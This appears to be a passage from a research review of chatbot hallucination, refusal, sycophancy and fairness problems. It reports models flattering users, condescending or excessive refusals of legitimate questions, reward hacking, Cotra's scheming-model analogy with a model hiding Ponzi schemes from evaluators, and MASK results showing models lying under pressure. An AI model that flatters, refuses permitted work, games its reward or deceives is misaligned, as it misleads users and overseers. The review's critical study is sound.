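Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) offer a standard questionnaire in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, with ten paired statements such as "The LLM presented false information in a confident and misleading manner". To test it, 193 people each questioned two of five free chatbots for 15 minutes apiece. They asked at least three questions whose answers they knew or could check, and at least three trick questions, such as one about the career of a nonexistent chemist.

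On a scale from −1 to +1, participants rated the chatbots 0.34 for factual accuracy, 0.18 for sources they could verify and 0.09 for not being deceptive. Their main complaint was apparently that they could not tell when an answer was wrong. The trick questions were meant to provoke mistakes, so the scores do not describe ordinary use.

Müller and colleagues stress that the questionnaire measures how reliable a chatbot seems, and they have not yet compared it with any objective measure. Users can't report errors they don't notice, so a chatbot that is wrong in convincing ways would score well. People missed many subtle fabrications in the earlier experiment, so this is a serious limit on using the scale alone. It would be more informative alongside a factuality benchmark, since the main concern is chatbots that seem much more reliable than they are.

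### Getting no for an answer

A user who gets no help may not know why. In *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) use the term "denial" both when a model is technically unable to fulfill a request and when a policy forbids it. Developers need different fixes for abstention and refusal, but either one can leave the user without an answer.

People usually soften a refusal by apologizing, hedging, giving their reasons first or suggesting an alternative. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies the wording of language models' refusals and finds that the models mostly don't do this. About 90% of the refusals were explicit, none of the models hedged, and an explanation came before the refusal in only 3% of cases. The models tended instead to express disapproval of the request. Explicit refusals have the advantage of being clear to the user, but disapproval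 is harder to defend when the request was harmless.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants saw correct answers, hallucinations and, in most conditions, refusals. Explaining the refusals made people more satisfied with them when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. Refusals did not significantly change how satisfied people were with the other answers, whether correct or hallucinated. But people who saw a few refusals with explanations were slightly less satisfied overall than people who saw none. A company that went by satisfaction alone would therefore have some reason to let its chatbot guess.

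*Beyond Compliance* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that a refusal's tone and content both matter, but few studies have tested refusals that fit the norms of a particular field, such as creative writing. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that users who felt a chatbot had complied with them also tended to be more satisfied and less frustrated. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to offer whatever part of a request is safe. The chatbot in the blood pressure exchange could tell the user that feeling fine proves little, while declining to say whether they still need the pills.

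Refusals may also need to be studied as part of a whole conversation rather than one at a time. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) treats refusals in mental health support as experiences that develop within a conversation. The same refusal is presumably harder to take after an hour of confiding in a chatbot than at the start.

### The app as well as the model

People talk to a product, and the model is only one part of it. The company adds hidden instructions, safety filters and sometimes a memory of earlier chats, and it may route a question to a different model. Researchers usually bypass these additions by sending their prompts through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets a program query the model directly. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review in which 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy relied mainly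 on APIs.

Klem and Peters sent the same prompts to four models through the API and the consumer app, and collected 57,000 responses. They adapted an existing benchmark, ELEPHANT, which uses posts from the same Reddit forum. GPT-4o scored replies to 1,000 posts on whether they validated the poster, softened their criticism and accepted the poster's framing. To test for *moral sycophancy*, Klem and Peters presented another 1,000 conflicts, each told once from either side, and asked for a one-word verdict on each version. A model failed if it found the person asking not at fault both times.

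| Model | All four measures, API | All four measures, app | Moral sycophancy, API | Moral sycophancy, app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Three of the four models were clearly more sycophantic in the app than through the API. ChatGPT accepted the poster's framing in 62.8% of replies through the API and 92.7% in the app. If this holds more widely, API studies understate the sycophancy that most of the public encounters.

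DeepSeek reversed the pattern only on the moral test, where its app scored lower than its API. On the other three measures its app scored 1 to 6 points higher, like most of the other apps. Klem and Peters suggest that the reversal may partly reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony. That explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because the same company built both. A more mundane possibility is that the model tends to say the user did nothing wrong when it has to answer in one word through the API, and that something in the app disrupts this tendency. The study cannot show which feature of any app caused a difference.

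The automated judge is the study's weak point. Two people rated 100 of the replies, and Klem and Peters calculated agreement using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa ranged from 0.19 to 0.34 between the judge and either person, depending on the measure, and from 0.36 to 0.62 between the two people, so the task was hard for them too. The judge also rated the replies as more sycophantic than the people did, marking 53% as accepting the poster's framing, compared with their 31% and 36%.

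The percentages for the judged measures are therefore probably too high. The gap between app and API could still be real if the judge errs equally on both, but not if it scores the app's friendlier manner as sycophancy. The moral test needs no judge because its verdicts are single words. It shows the same rise for three models and the same reversal for DeepSeek, and is the study's strongest evidence that using the app rather than the API makes a difference.

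### What an interface can change

If the harm depends partly on the product, a company can reduce it without retraining the model. The easiest change is to add a warning, and the 2024 experiment suggests that this helps a little with false answers. There is less reason to expect a warning to help with sycophancy. The "AI" label in the *Science* experiments made people more skeptical of the source but no less receptive to its verdict, and a general warning would not tell users which replies were flattering. Cheng and colleagues propose cues that point out sycophancy itself, along with public education, but tested neither.

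*Friction* means deliberately slowing the user down, for example by asking for the user's answer before showing the chatbot's. The research that Müller and colleagues review suggests that such steps can reduce over-reliance, as can explanations that make an answer easier to check, but that explanations that merely look authoritative do not. However, a step that helps against hallucination could make sycophancy worse. The students who debugged programs wrote down their theories before they opened the chatbot, which gave the sycophantic version something to agree with. A company that tracks return visits also has little reason to add friction, which annoys users, or to remove flattery, which brings them back.

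Better wording can make a refusal easier to accept, but the user still doesn't get what they asked for, and explanations lose their effect when refusals are common. Changing only the tone of a sycophantic reply seems unlikely to work, since the warm and neutral replies in the *Science* experiments did equal damage. The content has to change, for example by bringing up the other person's point of view, which the sycophantic replies did less often.

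Cheng and colleagues also want developers to audit behavior before release and to optimize for long-term outcomes as well as immediate satisfaction. Optimizing for long-term outcomes would require evidence that hardly exists yet. Participants in the *Science* experiments read one reply or had one conversation, and the students spent 10 to 15 minutes on each program. To learn whether people apologize less over a year, or whether students eventually catch their own mistakes, researchers would have to follow them for months, which is expensive. The product would also change during that time. Klem and Peters collected their data from the apps over just 19 days, and OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model on the sixth day.

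## Fairness research: unequal treatment of different groups

The experiments on debugging and on quarrels mostly report averages across all participants. Fairness researchers ask how results differ between groups. A system that fails in 1% of cases might fail everyone 1% of the time, or it might fail 20% of the time for a group that makes up 5% of its users and never for anyone else. The overall error rate is the same either way, so a developer who trains a model to lower that rate has little reason to check how the failures are distributed.

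An overall error rate can hide failures that affect a small group, even when that group depends on the system most. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 0.06% of people have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. In a random sample of 10,000 users, about six would have it. A speech recognition system could fail all six every time and add less than a tenth of a percentage point to its overall error rate. Aphasia often makes typing difficult too, so these users may have no alternative to speech recognition.

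### Harms and audits

Fairness researchers distinguish several kinds of harm. A system causes an *allocative harm* when it withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a job, from a group. It causes a *representational harm* when it reinforces a group's lower standing, for example by repeating a stereotype or mocking how people speak. It causes a *quality-of-service harm* when it works worse for one group of users or for questions about one group. A single error can cause all three. Suppose a transcription tool adds a violent sentence to the transcript of a job interview with an applicant who has aphasia. The tool has worked worse for that applicant, the sentence makes people with aphasia look dangerous, and the employer's screening software may rank the applicant lower because of it.

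The usual way to look for such harms in a chatbot is a *paired-prompt audit*. Researchers write a request and change only the group it mentions. If the replies differ by more than chance would explain, the change of group must be the reason. The researchers don't need a reference answer, because a model that refuses a request for one group and grants it for another is inconsistent whether or not it should have refused. But real users from different groups also differ in what they ask and how they phrase it, and the audit misses any harm that comes from those differences because it holds them fixed.

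### Invented sentences in transcripts

The best-known fairness study of hallucination, *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), used recordings of real people instead of paired prompts. It tested Whisper, an OpenAI system that turns speech into text. Like a chatbot, Whisper generates text piece by piece, and it can produce fluent sentences when nobody is speaking. The researchers ran it on 13,140 short segments from interviews with people with and without aphasia, and compared its output with human-written transcripts.

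To find invented text, the researchers ran the segments through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. They expected the words actually spoken to come out much the same both times, and the invented text to vary. For example, one speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter." The first transcript continued with a mixing bowl and softened butter, and the second with sticks dipped in egg wash. A program selected segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript, and the researchers checked these by hand. This method misses any invented text that came out the same both times, so it probably undercounts.

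The transcripts of 187 segments, or 1.4%, contained text confirmed to be invented. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for those without. Among speakers matched on age, gender, race, education and other traits, the gap was slightly wider, at 1.8% and 1.1%. Of the transcripts with invented text, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up name or diagnosis, or a link to a website. One transcript added a "terror knife" and several killings to a story about a boy and an umbrella.

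A gap of half a percentage point is modest. Whisper invented text in 92 segments from people with aphasia, compared with the roughly 65 expected at the other speakers' rate. But the gap may have widened as Whisper improved. In December 2023, after OpenAI had updated the system, Koenecke and colleagues reran it on the 187 segments where it had invented text and found inventions in only 12. Nine of those 12 came from speakers with aphasia, who had accounted for about half of the original 187. These numbers are too small to establish that the gap widened, but an overall error rate would have shown only the improvement.

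The 2026 study by Mei and colleagues, largely the same team, reached a similar conclusion. Its transcripts date from October 2023, so like the first study it describes past rather than current systems. The researchers confirmed 56 inventions by Whisper, 53 of them in the speech of people with aphasia. Inventions appeared in at least 1.2% of those speakers' segments and 0.2% of the control group's. The researchers found none from the five competing services they tested.

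Pauses explain part of the gap. In the 2024 study, 41% of the average recording of a speaker with aphasia contained little or no speech, compared with 15% for speakers without it, and longer silences made invented text more likely. But when Mei and colleagues controlled for silence, background noise and demographics, aphasia still multiplied the odds of invented text by about 4.5.

They also show how a ranking can mislead. Transcription is usually scored by *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken. The average rate across six services was 7% for the control group, 13% for people with fluent aphasia and 21% for people with non-fluent aphasia. Whisper ranked third of the six for the mildest type of aphasia and last for the most severe. That last place is uncertain because only 12 speakers had the most severe type, but a buyer who chose a service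 by its overall score could easily choose the wrong one for these patients. An Associated Press investigation that the researchers cite found that a tool built on Whisper had transcribed over 7 million doctor visits.

### Worse answers for users who seem less educated

Chatbots can also give different answers depending on who seems to be asking. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested this by putting a short biography of the user before 1,817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and science. The biographies varied the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 all answered the misconception questions less accurately when the user had little education or was not a native English speaker. Claude was also clearly less accurate on the science questions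 for less educated users, but the drop for GPT-4 was not statistically significant.

Claude also refused almost 11% of questions from less educated, non-native speakers, compared with 3.6% when the prompt had no biography. The other two models showed no such increase. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users and less than 1% of its refusals to highly educated users. One refusal described the question's terminology as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village." Claude answered some of the same questions correctly for other users, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain those refusals.

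The biographies are the study's main weakness. A language model wrote most of them, and the researchers acknowledge that the biographies caricature the people they describe and may exaggerate the effect. Few users would introduce themselves that way before asking a science question, but a chatbot with a memory can carry such details over from earlier conversations.

*No for Some, Yes for Others*, a larger follow-up, tested how 15 descriptions of a person's gender, race, religion or disability affected wrongful refusals by 16 models. The descriptions mattered less as models became more capable, while the choice of model made a significant difference. The tasks were classification exercises, such as judging whether a text is offensive, so the result doesn't show that newer models give everyone equally accurate answers.

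### When a refusal protects and when it excludes

Hallucinations are clearly unwanted, but whether a refusal harms a group depends on who is asking and why. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) studied requests to write something abusive about a group. They filled 800 templates with each of 41 groups and sent them to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. Across the models, refusals were most common when the target was Mexican, transgender, Jewish or Muslim, and least common for Americans, Canadians, French people, men, women and Taoists, though GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

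Here a refusal protects the group named in the request, so groups with lower refusal rates are worse off. Khorramrouz and Levy conclude that a model should judge a request by its content and intent, whichever group it names. They add that uneven protection puts everyone at risk, because abuse written about one group can be adapted to another.

Taoists had the lowest refusal rate of the ten religions in every model, although they are a small minority in most countries. A policy of refusing more often when the target of an insult already faces violence would be reasonable, because the same insult is more dangerous in those cases, but it doesn't explain the results well. A likelier explanation is that the safety training contained many examples of antisemitic and anti-Muslim abuse and very few about Taoists. Nobody outside the companies can check this, because the training data are not public.

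The refusal rates are fairly reliable, because the automated labels for full refusals scored 98% against human labels on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The labels for full compliance and for compliance with a disclaimer scored only about 55%, so the study is weaker evidence of how freely a model helped when it answered.

Refusing a legitimate request excludes the user. In *Refusal as Silence*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4V, a model that can read images, to classify a person in a picture as male or female. They kept the image and task the same but varied whether the prompt presented the user as male, female, non-binary or transgender. They report gendered disparities in the refusals and argue that refusing is an act of communication that may give people unequal access to knowledge. Refusal resembles silence in that a user who is refused cannot see that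 someone else got an answer.

Refusal rates can also vary with the ethnicity of the person in an image. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026) tested six models with questions about images of people from five ethnic groups. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the questions about Asian people and 35.4% of those about Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% for Asian people and 49.1% for Middle Eastern people. The other four models almost never refused. The paper describes refusal rates that vary "from 0 to 65% across groups", but most of that range comes from differences between models. The largest gap between groups within a single model is about 16 points.

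Refusals can also vary with the language of the prompt. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 4,900 unfinished English sentences and their machine translations into Swahili to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each sentence named a kind of person, as in "A refugee is known for...". GPT-5.2 refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones. Gemini refused none in either language.

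Of the 169 refusals, 104 concerned race or ethnicity. Zhang and colleagues give refusal rates of 17.8% for "Black person", 11.8% for "Asian person" and 8.9% for "Jewish person", but these seem to be shares of the 169 refusals (30, 20 and 15 of them). The study used 50 sentence templates, so the refusal rate for any one description should be a multiple of 2%, which these figures are not. If they are shares of all refusals, GPT-5.2 refused 30 of the 50 English prompts about a Black person, a rate of 60% rather than 17.8%.

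The researchers infer that the refusals respond to particular English words rather than to meaning. They also argue that translation quality cannot affect this comparison, which goes too far. Native speakers found systematic errors in the Swahili, and a clumsy translation could lose the phrase that would have triggered a refusal. But this is unlikely to have happened every time, so their explanation is probably right for most of the gap.

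It is less clear which language is served better. Zhang and colleagues treat the English refusals as mistakes because the prompts are neutral, but a model that finishes "A Black person tends to..." in a few words can easily produce a stereotype. GPT-5.2's completions about race and ethnicity were stereotyped in 39.2% of cases in English and 51.2% in Swahili. The refusals may account for much of that difference. The paper's statistics imply 600 such prompts in each language, and if the 104 refusals were counted as free of stereotypes, the English rate among the prompts GPT-5.2 answered would be about 47%.

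### Does sycophancy depend on who the user is?

Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite earlier work on models that endorse misconceptions when the user seems less educated. They suggest that preference training may be the cause, since raters who know little about a topic are likely to reward answers that confirm what they already believe. A chatbot that stores information about its users would have plenty of details that could lead it to treat them differently.

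*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges used a chatbot as they normally would, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas adapted from posts condemned on the Reddit forum used in the HCI studies. A reply counted as sycophantic if it gave no hint that the user was at fault. The models answered without context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short *memory profile* summarizing what the history revealed about the student.

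| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

Context often made the models more agreeable, but the size of the increase was not significantly associated with the students' gender or political views. Conversations unrelated to the user also raised agreement, by 15 points for Llama and 9 for Gemini. So at least some of the effect seems to come from having any context at all.

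This is weak evidence that models are equally sycophantic toward different groups. The analysis compared 19 men with 19 other students, too few to detect anything but a large difference. It did not test for differences by race, age, disability or first language, and all the participants were in college, so it could not have found the education effect that Poole-Dayan and colleagues reported for accuracy. Jain and colleagues also note that an earlier study led by Myra Cheng found less agreement when the person seeking advice was a man. Their own dilemmas did not mention the user's gender, although most of the conversation histories and profiles did.

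Group differences could also arise indirectly, if models infer some groups' views more accurately than others' and so mirror those groups more. The researchers had two of the models explain political topics, and students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Explanations moved toward a student's views only when the model could infer those views from the conversations. The sample was too small to test whether this effect differs between groups.

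For now, the fairness framing fits sycophancy less well than it fits hallucination or refusal. A flattering chatbot may harm people who aren't its users. If it tells a user they were right in a quarrel, for example, the other person may never get an apology. An audit that sorts replies by the user's group would miss that harm.

### From an audit to a fix

The simplest remedy is *disaggregated reporting*, publishing results for each group as well as overall. It often requires no new tests, only information about who the speakers or users are, which raises privacy concerns. It is also limited because finer divisions leave fewer people in each group.

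Data in more languages would help address the causes of unequal treatment. Zhang and colleagues point out that Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, is 42.6% English and 0.01% Swahili, although more than 100 million people speak Swahili. Safety training and testing are also mostly in English.

Involving the people affected can change what counts as a correct answer. Mei and colleagues asked six people with aphasia how a transcript should treat their hesitations and repetitions. All six preferred the version that removed them, because it came closest to what they had meant to say. For speakers with aphasia, Whisper scored better than Amazon's service when the reference transcript kept most of the hesitations and repetitions, but worse when the reference left them out. Six people are too few to represent everyone with aphasia, and a therapist tracking a patient's recovery may want a transcript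 that includes every hesitation and repetition. But the evaluation needs a reference, and researchers had usually chosen one without asking the people affected.

Accountability means making companies answer for the results. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a public system that tracks refusals over time on more than 400 social issues, so that outsiders can notice when a company quietly changes its policy. Laws can also hold companies accountable. New York City requires fairness audits of automated hiring tools, and Koenecke and colleagues argue that using biased transcripts to assess job applicants may violate the Americans with Disabilities Act.

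An engineer might object that little of this explains how to change the model. Training needs a score to optimize, and equality between groups is a poor one on its own because a developer could equalize refusals by refusing everyone, or equalize transcription errors by making them more common for speakers without aphasia. Consultation may produce conflicting preferences, and public tracking shows only that something has changed.

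An audit can show engineers where to look. After Koenecke and colleagues linked Whisper's invented text to silence, other researchers tried to stop the model from transcribing audio that contains no speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reduced such inventions by more than 80% without making Whisper less accurate on speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjusted the model's internal signals while it was running. On their test of non-speech audio, this cut the share of recordings for which Whisper's large-v3 model invented text from 86.9% to 27.3%, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. The starting rate depends heavily on the test, since an earlier study cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) put it at 40.3% for the same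 model.

These results leave the original question open, and researchers would have to test the improved models on both groups again to answer it. A recording without speech is a much simpler case than a person with aphasia who pauses mid-sentence, and a large average improvement can leave the gap between speakers in place, as the December 2023 rerun suggested. Some remedies need no training; for example, a hospital that had seen the 2023 results could have switched to a service in which the researchers found no invented text.

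## Alignment research: a result of what training rewards

An audit can show which users a model fails without explaining why. Alignment researchers usually look for the explanation in training. Developers want replies that are true, useful and safe, but they cannot score those qualities directly, so they train the model on a substitute, such as readers' ratings of the replies. Where the substitute differs from the aim, training pushes the model toward the substitute.

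This framing traces sycophancy, hallucination and refusal to a common cause. If raters like praise, training produces praise. If they can't tell a real citation from an invented one, training doesn't favor the real one. If they mark every cautious reply as safe, training produces refusals. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the true aim and the measured reward the *proxy gap*, and treats sycophancy and fabricated reasoning as two ways of exploiting it. The framing also explains why these behaviors persist in very capable models, which may simply be better at earning the reward.

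### Learning to seek approval

In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some applicants sincerely want to help ("Saints"), some will do whatever pleases the child in the short term ("Sycophants"), and some have plans of their own ("Schemers"). The child can judge them only by how they behave in the interview, where all three types can do well. Training likewise selects a model by its outward behavior, and several kinds of model could earn the same approval.

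In one of Cotra's examples, a model gives financial advice and earns approval when its customers make money. It might learn to put them into Ponzi schemes, which appear to pay very well. If evaluators notice and penalize this, the model might become honest or might only get better at hiding the schemes, and the evaluators would struggle to tell which had happened.

Cotra was writing about systems much more powerful than those of 2021, and she notes that optimists find the analogy too anthropomorphic. Her wording has nevertheless spread. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on AI sycophancy defines it as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly" pursues human approval. That is a claim about what the model is aiming for, but most of the evidence supports only the weaker claim that training sometimes rewards agreement.

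Some of the first evidence came from Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They gave models multiple-choice questions from users who had first stated a view, for example on politics or philosophy, and found that models trained on human feedback tended to choose answers that matched it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, then examined the feedback itself. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the human rater's choice 71.3% of the time. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But raters also favored truthful replies, and no single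 feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. For 95% of them, it gave a higher score to a persuasive reply endorsing the misconception than to a correction without an explanation. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. The researchers picked each sycophantic reply as the best of 4,096 attempts, so the test shows how the reward model scores very convincing falsehoods, not typical replies.

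Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used it to choose the best of up to 32 replies, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured declined. During reinforcement learning, two of the three increased. The language model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, which implies that earlier stages of training also contributed.

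### When training amplifies agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when preference training makes a model more sycophantic. They start with the probability the model gives each possible reply before that training. An idealized version of the training multiplies each probability by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward and β is how strongly the training favors high rewards, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

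When a user holds a false belief, the possible replies can be divided into those that agree and those that correct the user. Agreement becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(βr) is higher among the agreeing replies than among the correcting ones. If β is small, this reduces to agreeing replies having a higher average reward.

Suppose the original model agrees with the user in 30% of its replies, and that agreeing replies earn a reward of 0.5 while corrections earn 0. With β = 1, the agreeing replies get a weight of 0.3 × e^0.5, or about 0.495, and the corrections keep a weight of 0.7. Agreement rises to 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.7), or 41%. With β = 2, it rises to 54%. If the original model had agreed only 1% of the time, training with β = 1 would have raised that to 1.6%, so training adds little agreement when the model already gives the right answer a high probability.

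Average rewards can be misleading when training optimizes strongly for reward. Suppose every correction earns 0.5, while nine out of ten agreeing replies earn 0 and the tenth earns 3. The agreeing replies then average only 0.3. Under weak optimization (β = 0.1), agreement falls from 30% to 29.7%. Under stronger optimization (β = 1), it rises to 43%, because training gives the rare high-scoring replies much more weight. A developer who compared only average rewards would miss this increase.

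The reward gap comes from the raters' choices. The usual method of training a reward model converts the share of comparisons that a reply wins into a difference in reward by taking the log-odds. The gap of 0.5 in the first example means raters chose the agreeing reply 62% of the time, a modest preference. But light training can reduce agreement even when agreeing replies win most comparisons. For example, if they win 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairings but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds is slightly negative.

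Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, as happens when a user clicks the thumbs-up button in a chat app.

They did test the main prediction. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored the replies with publicly available reward models. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then generated several new replies to each question and selected the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others. This is good evidence for the alignment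 framing, because the difference in average scores predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall. It may also explain the mixed results from 2023, since the overall effect depends on which kind of question is more common.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to return agreement to its original level. In the first example, a penalty of 0.5 brings agreement back to 30%. They prove that, of all the ways to prevent an increase in agreement, this one changes the trained model the least.

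But it leaves the model as sycophantic as it was before preference training. It also requires knowing which beliefs are false and detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when the agreement is only implied. A model trained against a faulty detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The researchers did not train a model with their penalty, although they cite an earlier study in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

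### Preference data and user profiles

Shapira and colleagues count only agreement with false beliefs as sycophancy, but a rater may often be right to prefer agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) therefore used a language model to judge whether each user's claim deserved agreement. The model matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 test items.

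They applied it to three collections of human preferences. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable reply minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| Dataset | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (public votes) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
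| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. That is a fair summary of HH-RLHF, the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had analyzed, but a poor one of Chatbot Arena, where the preference was stronger for invalid moral claims than for valid factual ones. A developer who relied on public votes like Chatbot Arena's would therefore have more reason to worry about sycophancy. The study did not train models on these preferences, so it cannot show how much sycophancy each dataset would produce.

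Information supplied after training had a larger effect. The researchers sent 14 models 3,298 messages designed to draw unwarranted agreement, with and without a paragraph describing the user. The description raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of someone else made little difference.

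Past conversations mattered less. Long exchanges with a user persona raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when that persona was not the one asking. Long exchanges about math, science and coding lowered it by 1.5 points. Jain and colleagues had found in their study of college students that even conversations unrelated to the user could make models more agreeable. Whether a conversation is social or technical may matter more than whether it involved the current user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used invented users, so their figures do not show how often models agree inappropriately in real products.

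A profile can change a model's behavior without further training, so a reward model is not the only possible cause. But training presumably affects how strongly a model responds to a profile, given how much the 14 models differed.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

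OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second account explained that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights, and that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other changes involved memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

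OpenAI's automated tests mostly looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. A small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because OpenAI judged it by thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are close to the signal that had apparently caused the problem in training. In the *Science* experiments on quarrels, participants likewise gave higher ratings to replies that took their side.

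OpenAI then decided to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as hallucination, deception and personality block a release even if the metrics look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes. In its first account, it had said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and offer more personalization. Although choosing a chatbot's personality differs from giving it a profile of the user, more personalization is an odd remedy for sycophancy, given the Meta results and OpenAI's observation that memory sometimes made the problem worse.

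The episode fits the alignment framing well but doesn't isolate the cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once. The company called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports the effect of removing only the thumbs-up signal.

### Did the model know better?

Alignment researchers who study hallucination want to know whether a model gives a false answer because it lacks the right one or because something rewards the false one. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates accuracy from honesty. It defines a model's *belief* as the answer the model gives consistently when nothing is pushing it toward another. A model is accurate if its belief is true, and honest if what it says matches its belief. A *lie* is a statement that contradicts the belief and is meant to be taken as true.

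In the blood pressure exchange, a researcher could ask the chatbot several times, in neutral terms, whether the cited trial exists. If the answer is consistently no, citing the trial was dishonest in this sense, and better knowledge would not have helped. If the answer is consistently yes, the chatbot is inaccurate. If the answers vary, MASK would treat the chatbot as having no belief about the trial and would not count the citation as a lie. Many invented citations probably belong to this last group.

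MASK contains about 1,500 human-written situations in which a false statement would be useful. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds, including prompts that invite a model to invent statistics or stand by an earlier falsehood. The model also answers three times about the same fact without pressure, and answers two indirect questions as well if the answer is yes or no. Another language model extracts the answers so that a program can compare them.

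Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across a wider set of 27, models trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). This pattern is the best argument that more knowledge will not fix dishonesty. Ren and colleagues also took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether its answer had been true, and its replies matched their labels in 83.6% of cases.

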